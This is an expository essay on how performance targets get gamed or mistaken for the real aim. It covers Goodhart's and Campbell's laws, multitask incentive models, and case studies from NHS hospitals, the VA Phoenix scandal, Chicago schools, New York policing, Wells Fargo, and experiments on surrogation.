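In *The dynamics of bureaucracy*, first published in 1955, Blau (1963) studied an American public employment office where interviewers were supposed to match job seekers with employers. Supervisors at first judged the interviewers by how many interviews they held. Martin, in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, a summary of a 1956 article by V. F. Ridgway, reports that the interviewers hurried through the interviews and placed very few applicants. Calling employers and thinking about who would suit a job took time and added nothing to the count. Austin (1996) points out in *Measuring and Managing Performance in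 Organizations* that the interviews were worthless if nobody contacted employers, however hard the staff worked at them.

Managers then added statistics closer to the aim, including the number of placements, which gave interviewers a reason to find people jobs. bioinfoxy's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2008), a blog post retelling Austin's account, explains that management wanted to know whether people were still in their jobs six months later. Employers who had filled their vacancies had no interest in answering that question, so management used the number of placements and the ratio of interviews to placements instead. Interviewers responded by placing unqualified candidates and destroying the records of interviews that had not led to a placement.

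The ratio reversed the earlier incentive, so an unsuccessful interview now hurt the interviewer instead of helping her. An interviewer who holds 100 interviews and places 20 people has a success rate of 20 percent. If she destroys the records of 50 failed interviews, her rate rises to 40 percent, although nobody else has found work.

Counting placements also encourages "creaming", or concentrating on the easiest clients. Placing a skilled typist may take twenty minutes and placing a laborer with a bad back several days, but each counts as one placement. The statistics also led interviewers to compete, and some hid job openings from their colleagues. A section whose members shared openings filled a larger proportion of them than a more competitive section did. Each section had only a handful of interviewers, so other differences between the sections may explain part of the gap.

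### Why adding measures may not help

Ridgway collected similar examples from other workplaces. In one law enforcement agency, investigators had a quota of eight cases a month. Toward the end of the month, they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent but difficult ones waiting. In a factory, managers trying to set monthly production records neglected repairs and maintenance.

Ridgway objected to measuring more of the job as a remedy because, in Martin's summary, an employee with several measures must judge for himself whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A production manager with targets for output, maintenance and quality still has to decide whether to stop the machines today. Combining the measures into one weighted score settles that question, but how well it does so depends on the judgment of whoever chose the weights. Ridgway described a composite score in the Air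 Force that led to tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews.

Managers cannot easily avoid the problem by promising to use figures only for information. Austin distinguishes motivational measurement, which managers use to change what people do, from informational measurement, which they use to learn how the work is going. The same number can serve either purpose. A report that a project is three weeks late can help a manager decide where to send extra staff, or whom to deny a raise. Employees know this and prepare for the motivational use. Ridgway thought that even purely informational measures are probably interpreted as "definitions of the important aspects" of a job.

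These cases show that rewarded measures can divert effort, but not how often they do. Ridgway wrote about measures that had gone wrong, and Austin looked for failures because managers tend to publicize their successes.

### Kerr, Campbell and Goodhart

Writers often treat Kerr's "folly", Campbell's law and Goodhart's law as the same idea, but they make different claims.

Kerr argues that an organization that hopes for one kind of behavior but rewards another will get the behavior it rewards. One of his examples is the orphanage, which is supposed to place children in good homes. The director's budget, staff and prestige depend largely on how many children live there, so it is rational for the director to make adoption difficult. This incentive remains even if the children are counted accurately, because each adoption lowers the count.

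In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now known as Campbell's law. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". In his view, heavy use also makes the indicator more likely to damage the activity it was meant to track. In the employment office, destroying records corrupted the indicator, and neglecting difficult clients corrupted the process.

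Campbell compared voting statistics with census figures in Chicago. People distrusted the voting figures but largely trusted the census, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. His explanation was that votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had hardly affected political decisions until recently. The comparison supports his claim that the more a measure is used to make decisions, the more it is corrupted, but he acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

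Goodhart's law describes how statistical relationships can stop being reliable for prediction. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it to control something. He was discussing monetary policy, where economists had estimated how the quantity of money moved with incomes and interest rates, and those relationships broke down in the early 1970s. This can happen without anyone cheating, simply because banks and borrowers respond to the new policy.

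The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader than Goodhart's and leaves out his point about statistical relationships. Suppose that employment offices with more placements also have more former clients in work six months later. A manager sees this and starts paying for placements. Interviewers push people into unsuitable jobs, the clients soon leave, and placements no longer predict lasting employment, which is the kind of breakdown Goodhart described. Kerr's folly can occur without such a breakdown, since the number of children in an orphanage remains an accurate count however the director behaves.

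### A model of two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom used a mathematical model to explain how paying for one task can harm another. In the model, an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others.

The result depends on whether the tasks compete for effort. Suppose an interviewer is willing to work eight hours a day for a salary and does not mind how she divides them between holding interviews and calling employers. Her supervisor can ask her to spend half the day on each. If he then pays a small bonus for every interview, she loses the bonus she could have earned whenever she spends time on calls, so she stops making them. If he can't measure the calls, the only way to protect them is to reduce the bonus, perhaps to zero.

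Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task. The employer can also give the measurable tasks to one employee and the rest to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also implies that incentives do less harm when tasks support each other. A nurse paid to keep better records may also give better care, because the records help her notice changes in a patient.

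George Baker, another economist, developed a simpler version that shows how much a poor measure costs. The employee chooses an amount of effort for each of two tasks, written a = (a₁, a₂). Three quantities follow from that choice:

- The value to the employer is f·a, which means f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. The numbers in f state how much a unit of effort on each task contributes to the aim.
- The measure is g·a, or g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The numbers in g state how much a unit of effort on each task raises the measure.
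- The cost of effort to the employee is |a|²/2, or (a₁² + a₂²)/2. Each additional unit of effort on a task is therefore harder than the one before.

The employee receives a salary plus b for each point on the measure. An extra unit of effort on the first task earns her bg₁ and costs her a₁, so she adds effort until the two are equal. The same is true of the second task, so a = bg. The value f does not appear in this equation because she responds only to what the measure records.

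The employer wants to maximize the surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. Pay does not change the surplus because it only moves money between employer and worker. Substituting a = bg gives a surplus of b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. The value grows in proportion to the reward rate b, while the cost grows with its square. Raising the rate therefore increases the surplus until b = f·g/|g|², the best rate, and reduces it after that.

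### Two worked cases

Let f = (1, 1), so that both tasks are equally valuable. If the employer could observe and direct all effort, he would ask for one unit on each task. The work would be worth 2 and cost 1, leaving a surplus of 1, the largest possible.

| Measure | Reward rate | Effort on each task | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, employer directs effort | – | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
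| g = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g = (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| g = (1, −0.5) | 1 | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| No reward | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With g = (1, 0), the measure captures the first task perfectly and misses the second. The best reward rate is 1, which leads the employee to put one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second. This produces a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5. The surplus of 0.5 is half the best possible, but still more than there would be with no reward.

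With g = (1, −0.5), effort on the second task lowers the measure, as when a patient interview with a difficult client reduces an interviewer's daily count. The employee now gains by working against the second task, for example by discouraging difficult clients from coming back, which the table shows as negative effort. At the best rate of 0.4, she adds 0.4 to the value through the first task and destroys 0.2 through the second, for a net value of 0.2. Subtracting 0.1 for her effort leaves a surplus of 0.1, a tenth of the best possible.

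The last reward in the table is the most harmful. If the employer sets the rate at 1, as he would for the better measure, the employee produces 1 unit of value and destroys half a unit. The remaining 0.5 is less than the 0.625 cost of her effort, so the surplus is −0.125. In this case, any rate above 0.8 is worse than offering no reward. Yet the measure rises from 0.5 at the best rate to 1.25 at a rate of 1, so a manager who looked only at the measure would think the stronger reward was working better.

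At the best rate, the share of the ideal surplus that the employer obtains equals the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, so it is larger when they point more closely in the same direction. The share is one half in the first case, where the angle is 45 degrees, and one tenth in the second, where it is about 72 degrees. A strong correlation between the measure and the aim in past data does not show that the angle is small. In an economic boom, placements and lasting employment both rise whatever the interviewers do, so the two may move together for years without showing how interviewers would respond to a bonus. This is one way Goodhart's law can arise.

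In Baker's version, unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's, working on one task does not make the other harder, so with g = (1, 0) the second task gets no effort with or without the bonus. The bonus fails to encourage that task but does not draw effort away from it. A bonus would draw effort away only if the tasks competed for the employee's time, or if work on one lowered the measure.

### Motives and learning outside the model

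Baker's version assumes that an employee does nothing without a reward, but many teachers, nurses and interviewers work because they care about the result. Suppose professional pride leads an interviewer to put 0.8 units of effort into each task without a reward. Her work is worth 1.6, and subtracting 0.64 for the burden of her effort leaves a surplus of 0.96. If a bonus based on the first measure replaced her pride, and she then put one unit into the first task and none into the second, the surplus would fall to 0.5. Whether bonuses weaken such motives is an empirical question. Austin added internal motivation to his model and concluded that relying on trust and good intentions is often more efficient than checking.

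The list of possible actions is also fixed in the model, but real employees learn new ones. Suppose the employer rewards the first measure at a rate of 1, and interviewers later discover a way to alter records that raises the measure as much as honest work does but produces nothing. An interviewer will now put one unit of effort into honest work and one into altering records. The value is still 1, but the cost has risen from 0.5 to 1, so the surplus falls to zero. The best rate is now 0.5, which yields a surplus of only 0.25. A trial that ends before employees learn to game the measure may therefore overstate the reward's lasting benefit. Studies of targets in hospitals, schools and police forces need to run long enough to detect such gaming.

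In the model, both the employee and the employer know that the measure differs from the aim. The employee exploits the difference, and the employer allows for it when setting the reward. Austin suggests that real managers often mistake partial measurement for full measurement, and then they have no reason to keep the reward low. Employees may also lose sight of the difference, and this surrogation could persist even if their supervisor abolished the bonus.

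## What targets did in hospitals, schools, police forces and a bank

Blau could compare only a few small sections of one employment office, which all worked under the same statistics. England's National Health Service (NHS) allows a better comparison because, from 2001, the government published ratings of English hospitals and ambulance services based largely on whether they met targets, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar tax-funded services without such ratings.

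### Ambulances and waiting times in England

Targets in the NHS were meant to speed up treatment in a service where some patients waited more than a year for an operation. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the method "targets and terror". Each NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, received a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, including a few that officials considered key. Managers of failing trusts risked dismissal and public embarrassment, while managers of successful ones gained more independence.

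One key target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but some services still managed only about 40 percent in 1999–2000. By the end of 2002–03, the first year the target counted toward the ratings, even the worst service managed nearly 70 percent.

Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses declines gradually from one minute to the next. In the suspect records, it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped, which suggests that staff had slightly reduced times that were just over the limit. Services also disagreed about which calls to count, classing anywhere from under 10 percent to over 50 percent as life-threatening.

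Emergency departments had to treat, admit or discharge patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. But the official figure for stays under four hours in 2004–05 was 96 percent, while the figure from a patient survey was 77 percent. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while officials were measuring their performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. According to the health charity The King's Fund, 66 percent of patients admitted to a ward left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the deadline.

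In the worst case of harm that Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital honestly met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, which is probably an underestimate. The multitask model predicts this kind of shift, because new and returning patients competed for the same doctors' time.

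In the inquiries that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of the organizations had gamed a target. No one audited the figures systematically, and occasional inspections and spot checks uncovered most of the examples. Bevan and Hood therefore conclude that nobody knows how much of the dramatic reported improvement was genuine.

### Evidence that the English targets helped

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used Scotland as a comparison to estimate the effect of England's waiting-time targets. England set a maximum wait for non-emergency hospital treatment of 18 months in 2001 and lowered it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland's limit was stricter at first, at 12 months, but its government did not publish each hospital's results or threaten managers who missed the limit. The study measured how waits changed in each country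 after 2000 and subtracted the Scottish change from the English one.

By this method, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11 percent more non-emergency patients than they would have without the targets. Propper and colleagues found no drop in emergency admissions, no change in length of stay and no rise in death rates.

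Once the model allows for a common trend, average waits rose by about 12 days in Scotland and hardly changed in England, so most of the estimated 13-day effect comes from the Scottish rise. The result depends on assuming that English waits would also have risen without the targets, which is plausible because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar course to Scotland's. A separate analysis by Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that the size of the effect varied with the data used, but England had fewer long waits than Scotland in every dataset.

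Propper and colleagues did find some gaming, in which hospitals responded to the targets by taking patients off the waiting list, temporarily or permanently. The researchers concluded that these removals did not harm patients' health, but they judged this mainly by death rates, which would not have shown the blindness at the eye clinic.

*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) examined the four-hour target in all 155 English hospital trusts. Waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the study found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. This seems to conflict with ambulances queuing outside hospitals, but both may be true if such conduct was too rare or too brief to show in the national figures. An earlier paper, *Effort as Investment* (Friedman and Kelman, 2007), suggests why side effects might be small. When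 the government offered British hospitals rewards for limited periods, performance improved before and after those periods as well as during them. Hospitals that had only shifted staff temporarily should have slipped back afterwards. The pattern fits hospitals that trained people or reorganized the work, which would have lasting benefits.

The strongest evidence concerns deaths. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) started with the same spike that critics treated as a sign of gaming, in patients leaving just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the stays that ended well away from the deadline to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target, then compared the outcomes.

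Patients in the affected range left 21 minutes sooner on average, and those whom staff got out before the deadline instead of after it left 59 minutes sooner. Doctors ordered more tests, and the chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra patients admitted did not receive significantly more hospital treatment, so Gruber and colleagues regard these admissions as placeholders that stopped the clock. The government paid hospitals about 5 percent more for inpatient care as a result. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent.

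Either the shorter wait or the extra admissions could have saved these patients. Two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues point to the shorter wait. Patients with more serious diagnoses had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. On days when the wards were full, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but mortality fell by about the same amount. A later study of more than five million patients in England also linked waiting to deaths, with one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

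No systematic records of emergency waits exist from before the target, so Gruber and colleagues had to assume that staff did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. The data mostly support this assumption. The hurried patients were similar in age and predicted risk of death, and their past medical records were slightly worse, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The study also shows that one target can produce both gaming and real improvement, since staff admitted many patients only to meet the target but also treated sick people sooner.

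### Mid Staffordshire

National averages can hide a disaster at one hospital. In 2005 the board of the Mid Staffordshire trust, in central England, decided to seek foundation trust status, which brought more independence from the government. Bidgood (2013) explains in *NHS standards* that applicants had to show that their finances were sound and that they met targets, such as those for waiting times.

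Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that many patients had suffered appallingly between 2005 and 2009. He blamed the board for ignoring patients' concerns and tolerating poor standards. He attributed this failure partly to a focus on national access targets, according to HFMA's *The Francis report*, a summary for health service finance staff. An earlier investigation by the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, had found that doctors left seriously ill patients so they could treat minor cases who had waited almost four hours.

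Health officials had examined the trust before its application, and local scrutiny committees detected no systemic failings. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), the failings came to light partly through the hospital's mortality rates but mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining. Newspapers printed estimates of 400 to 1,200 excess deaths, although Francis had warned in an earlier report that the statistics could not support any particular number of avoidable deaths.

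The targets alone cannot explain why this hospital failed so badly, because every English hospital with an emergency department had the same four-hour target, and this hospital's board was also cutting jobs to save money. But the targets help explain why officials and the hospital's managers could believe it was doing well.

### Waiting lists in American veterans' hospitals

The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs set a target of 14 days between the date a veteran wanted an appointment and the date they got one. Managers' performance reviews and bonuses depended partly on the result. At the department's hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, schedulers could meet the target by recording the date of the first free appointment as the date the veteran had asked for, so the computer showed no wait. Staff also left veterans off the official electronic waiting list.

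In 2014 the department's inspector general checked a sample of 226 veterans seeking a first primary care appointment. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days, but investigators found that it was 115. They also found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for care but were not on the official list. They reviewed medical records and found 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not establish that the delays had caused the deaths.

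The scandal became public because a retired Phoenix doctor, Sam Foote, contacted the inspector general and then the press. But senior officials already knew about the methods. In 2010 one of them had listed the common scheduling tricks in a memo to managers and told them to stop. In a 2014 national audit, 13 percent of schedulers reported being told to enter a different date from the one the veteran had requested. The auditors judged that the department could not have met the 14-day target with the staff and demand it had. The department removed the target from managers' reviews.

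Waiting time was a reasonable measure, because shorter waits would have helped veterans as much as they helped English patients. But people who could not shorten the wait could easily record a false appointment date.

### Altered tests in Chicago and exemptions in Texas

Schools give tests to find out what children have learned. In 1996 Chicago began requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score before moving up, and it put schools with low reading scores on probation. Teachers collected the answer sheets, so a teacher who wanted higher scores could fill in blanks or change wrong answers.

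For a 2003 study, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for such changes in test records from 1993 to 2000. They searched for classrooms that had both a large jump in scores that disappeared the following year, when the children had another teacher, and a suspicious pattern of answers. For example, many pupils might give the same answers to a run of questions, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. An excellent teacher might produce the jump, but is much less likely to produce the answer patterns as well.

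Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure may be higher, because a careful teacher who changed a few scattered answers would escape notice. Cheating became more common when the stakes rose. The Chicago school system then let them test their method for detecting cheating by retesting selected classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms they suspected, while classrooms with large gains but ordinary answer patterns mostly kept their gains.

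Cheating explains only a small part of the rise in Chicago's scores. In a 2005 study, Jacob found that scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996, but younger pupils did no better on a state test that mattered less. Teachers spent less time on science and social studies and placed more children in special education. Most of this was legal, and it is harder to judge than altering answers, because a child who practices the format of one reading test may also read a little better.

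John Bohte and Kenneth Meier studied goal displacement in several hundred Texas school districts. Texas rated its schools on the share of pupils who passed a state exam, and districts could exempt some children who had disabilities or were learning English. A district could therefore raise its pass rate by exempting weak pupils. Bohte and Meier treated high exemption rates as a sign of organizational cheating and argued that such rates should be more common where the work was difficult and resources were scarce. Their results broadly supported this.

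Bohte and Meier's measure is weak because a district with many recent immigrants has good reason to exempt more children. They used statistical controls for such differences, but no one can tell from exemption records why an official signed a particular form. Jacob and Levitt's evidence is stronger because there is no innocent explanation for an altered answer sheet.

### The dispute over New York crime statistics

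In 1994 the New York Police Department introduced CompStat to reduce crime. At its regular meetings, senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their latest crime figures. Commanders who could not show a fall in serious offenses faced humiliation in front of their colleagues and risked their careers.

John Eterno, a former police captain, and the political scientist Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers about this pressure. More than a hundred said they knew of crime reports that colleagues had changed for unethical reasons. One method was to look up a low price for stolen property, because theft counted as a serious crime only if the goods were worth more than $1,000. Another was to discourage victims from filing reports. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded supervisors in his precinct. An internal investigation later confirmed that officers there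 had downgraded crimes or failed to record them.

The survey shows that manipulation happened but not how much, since several officers may have described the same incidents. In 2013 a committee of former federal prosecutors, appointed by the police commissioner, concluded that misclassification had an appreciable effect on some reported crime rates.

Franklin Zimring, a criminologist, compared the police figures with records that precinct commanders did not control. Health department records confirmed the fall in murders, and insurance claims confirmed the fall in car thefts. He concluded that the decline in New York crime since 1990 was real and very large. The two sides can be reconciled, because officers can reclassify a theft or a minor assault much more easily than a murder. The department could therefore have exaggerated the decline in some crimes, particularly in later years when further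 reductions were harder to achieve, even if crime did fall overall.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted to keep profitable customers for a long time. Customers who have a mortgage, a savings account and a credit card with one bank seldom leave it, so Wells Fargo counted how many products each household held and reported the number to investors. Executives promoted a goal of eight products per household. Branch employees had daily sales quotas and could earn bonuses for meeting them or lose their jobs for missing them.

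Employees responded by opening accounts customers had not requested, and sometimes moved money between accounts to make the new ones look active. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure in 2013, and the city sued the bank in 2015. In September 2016 regulators and the city imposed $185 million in penalties. By then the bank had fired about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices. It later raised its estimate of potentially unauthorized accounts from about 2 million to 3.5 million.

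The bank's independent directors published an investigation in April 2017. They blamed the branch division's sales culture and performance system, and a decentralized structure that gave the division's leaders too much freedom. Senior managers in the division knew that many employees could not meet the goals and referred to a "50/50 plan", meaning that they expected only half the regions to succeed. Yet they treated misconduct as the fault of individual employees and kept firing them. The directors recovered pay from the former chief executive and the former head of the division.

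The bank earned almost nothing from an unauthorized account. Its first round of refunds of fees on these accounts came to about $2.6 million, which is trivial for a bank of its size. The number of products customers held had been a useful sign of their loyalty when they chose the products themselves. Once employees opened accounts to meet quotas, the number rose without any change in loyalty, as Goodhart's law would predict.

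The eventual costs were far larger. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, and it didn't lift the cap until June 2025. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

### Whether goal setting itself is to blame

In hundreds of experiments, people have performed better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. *Goals Gone Wild*, a 2009 article by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, accepted this finding but argued that researchers had neglected the systematic harm goals can cause. In one of its examples, Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour in the early 1990s, and staff then overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs.

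They also cited an experiment in which students proofread a paragraph containing both grammatical and content errors. Students given a goal for one kind of error were less likely to correct both kinds than students asked only to do their best. In another experiment, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially when they fell just short of it.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had led much of the research on goal setting, published a reply the same year. They accused Ordóñez and colleagues of relying on anecdotes and selected studies while neglecting most of the evidence. They also argued that company scandals have many causes and that their own work had already identified the pitfalls of badly chosen goals.

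Locke and Latham are right that an anecdote such as Sears can show that a quota can lead to fraud, but not how often this happens. The size of their own literature is only limited reassurance, though, because experiments cannot detect losses on other tasks if they measure only the task with the goal, or detect cheating if they give people no chance to cheat. The English hospital studies avoid part of this problem because they measured waiting times along with deaths, admissions and other results that the targets did not cover.

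### When targets served the aim

High stakes do not explain why some targets failed and others worked. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over waiting times, and the targets still seem to have saved lives. Choosing a measure close to the aim is not enough either, since waiting time mattered as much to patients in Phoenix, where the target failed, as it did to patients in England.

A more important difference is whether people could meet the target by doing the work well. English hospitals could often treat patients sooner by reorganizing. Health spending was also rising quickly, although Propper and colleagues found shorter waits even after allowing for differences in spending. Schedulers in Phoenix could not create more doctors, and branch employees at Wells Fargo could not make customers want an eighth product. Managers in both organizations kept demanding results that many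 employees could not achieve honestly, while falsifying records took only a few minutes.

Targets are also riskier when the people under pressure to meet them record the results. The ambulance crews' managers, the Phoenix schedulers, the Chicago teachers and the New York commanders all had some control over the figures used to judge them. Murder statistics were harder to manipulate because another department counted the deaths.

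These comparisons are only suggestive, because the cases were chosen differently. Investigators studied Phoenix and Wells Fargo because something had gone wrong, while the economists studied the whole English service, including hundreds of departments that had no scandal. A statistical study of every veterans' hospital might have found benefits from the 14-day target, and a study of Mid Staffordshire alone would have made the four-hour target look disastrous.

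The best check in each case was a second source of information whose results did not earn employees a reward. In Phoenix, the inspector general reconstructed the waits and found that they contradicted the hospital's reports almost completely. In Chicago, a supervised second exam exposed the altered tests but confirmed many of the other gains. In England, patients surveyed reported much longer emergency waits than the official figures showed. Even so, the share reporting a stay under four hours rose from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent two years later.

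## How people come to treat the measure as the aim

The schedulers in Phoenix who recorded false dates knew how long veterans were really waiting. Other employees raise a number in good faith because they believe raising it is the job. *Let Me Explain!*, a 2020 Strategic Finance article for managers, gives the example of a company that judges its computer help desk by the number of requests each technician closes per shift. Technicians pick the easy requests, and the hard ones can wait for weeks. The technicians and their supervisors may come to believe that closing the most requests is the best way to serve the company.

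Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation*. Surrogation occurs when managers do not fully appreciate that a measure only represents an aim, and "act as though the measures were the construct of interest".

Surrogation and gaming can produce the same conduct. A technician who picks only easy requests may be gaming the count or may believe that a high count means good service. But a technician who reports closing a request that never existed must know the report is false, so this is gaming.

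Penalties for cheating do not affect the sincere technician. An auditor would find his figures accurate, and a threat to fire cheats would not worry him because he does not think he is one. He may also defend the measure against critics and, if the company promotes him, judge his own staff by it.

Some writers use "surrogation" more loosely. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) allows for conscious surrogation, such as lecturers raising grades to get better student evaluations. Those lecturers presumably know that generous grades do not improve their teaching, so they are gaming the evaluations. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* cites the unauthorized accounts at Wells Fargo as a famous case of surrogation. But branch employees who moved money between accounts to make them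 look active were knowingly disguising inactive accounts. Surrogation more plausibly explains why executives kept treating the number of products as a sign of loyalty, although they also benefited from reporting a higher number.

### How a number replaces an abstract aim

Surrogation seems to begin with an aim that is hard to picture. For example, a company may want to "delight the customers" and measure its progress with a satisfaction survey. Managers see the survey score every month but rarely see a delighted customer. To judge whether a new returns policy is working, they check the score, which is sensible. After many such decisions, they may stop asking whether customers are satisfied and ask only whether the score rose. If a customer complains while the score is high, managers are likely to dismiss the complaint as an exception.

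Choi and colleagues explain this with the theory of attribute substitution, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. A person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead, often without noticing. For example, a manager might answer "What is the survey score?" instead of the harder question, "Are our customers satisfied?"

A brain-imaging experiment supports part of this explanation. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) recorded people's brain activity as they processed phrases about measures and strategy. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active for the measures. More brain activity and slower responses were also associated with less surrogation. This is consistent with the idea that substituting the measure saves mental effort,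 but a correlation cannot show that making managers think for longer would prevent surrogation.

### Whether surrogation depends on pay

Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation and found that managers paid on a single measure of a strategic aim surrogated more than managers paid on several measures of the same aim. One likely reason is that several measures sometimes conflict. If the survey score and the number of complaints both rise, a manager has to judge which better reflects satisfaction, and this reminds her that neither is satisfaction itself. Ridgway objected to multiple measures because they force employees to make such judgments, but making them may also reduce surrogation.

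Experiments on pay cannot easily separate surrogation from self-interest. Akinyele asked 80 online workers to imagine managing a city's water treatment plant and to choose among nine cheaper ways of treating the water. All nine met the official standard but could reduce water quality. Half the participants received fixed pay, and the other half received 20 percent of the money they saved the plant. Akinyele numbered the options from one to nine and counted higher choices as more surrogation. The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay.

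Akinyele interprets the difference as surrogation, but participants on performance pay earned more by saving more, so someone who understood that savings were not the plant's whole purpose could have made the same choice for the money. The experiment also varied whether the city council was rigid or flexible, which made no significant difference. With only 20 people in each of the four groups, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

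An experiment without performance pay avoids this problem. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper that appears to be an early version of *Surrogation fundamentals* (Black, Meservy and colleagues, 2022), found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate. It also found support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. If this is right, loosening the link between measures and pay, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) advises, should reduce surrogation but not eliminate it.

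### The chess experiment

In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, Bentley (2019) tested whether surrogation outlasts the reward that encouraged it. Experienced chess players looked at unfinished games and bet on whether White or Black would win. For each game, they saw the material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores where they stand. Bentley compared the games using a chess program's score, which also accounts for position and is a better guide to who is winning.

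Players assigned to the role of employee bet on ten games in each of three phases:

1. They bet on their own behalf.
2. They bet on behalf of a boss, who compared the bets of four employees and divided a bonus among them. The boss saw the bets and the material count, but not the board, the program's score or the result of the game.
3. They bet on their own behalf again.

The players also wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. In the second phase, one group knew the boss would read their explanations, and the other knew the boss would not.

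Some games had a clear leader because of material and others because of position. In one pair of games, the program's scores were almost identical, at 4.34 and 4.36, but the material counts were 4 and 0. An experienced player should bet about the same on both. Bentley therefore measured bias toward the material count as the average bet on games with a material advantage minus the average bet on games with a positional advantage.

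Players whose boss could not read their explanations became more biased toward the material count in the second phase. They remained biased in the third phase, when there was no boss to please and the bias could only cost them money. A deliberate attempt to please a boss who saw little besides the count could therefore explain their bias in the second phase but not in the third. Players whose boss read their explanations bet much as they had at the start, and in the third phase they were more likely to write about aspects of the game that the material count misses.

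Both groups wrote explanations, so writing alone did not protect players from surrogation. The difference was that one group could justify an unusual bet to the boss who decided their bonus, even though the boss had no way to check what they wrote.

Strategic Finance suggests that people come to believe in a distortion they have practiced. A player who has favored the material count to impress his boss may be more comfortable thinking that the count is a good guide. If so, gaming can turn into surrogation, and preventing gaming would help prevent surrogation. Gaming cannot be the only cause, however, because the participants in *Surrogation* treated the measure as the aim without being paid to raise it.

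### Telling surrogation from gaming

Bentley's three phases provide a general test of whether people have come to treat the measure as the aim. The researcher gives people choices between an option that scores better on the measure and one that better serves the aim, and sees what they choose before, during and after a period in which raising the measure brings a reward.

| Person | Before the reward | During the reward | After the reward |
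|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the aim | Aim | Aim | Aim |
| Games the measure | Aim | Measure | Aim |
| Surrogates because of the reward | Aim | Measure | Measure |

The choices before the reward are needed because some people may not know the difference between the measure and the aim. A chess beginner would favor the material count in all three phases because he cannot judge a position. The choices after the reward must also have no hidden stakes. An employee who suspects her supervisor will see her answers has a reason to keep favoring the measure, so a researcher could mistake her caution for surrogation.

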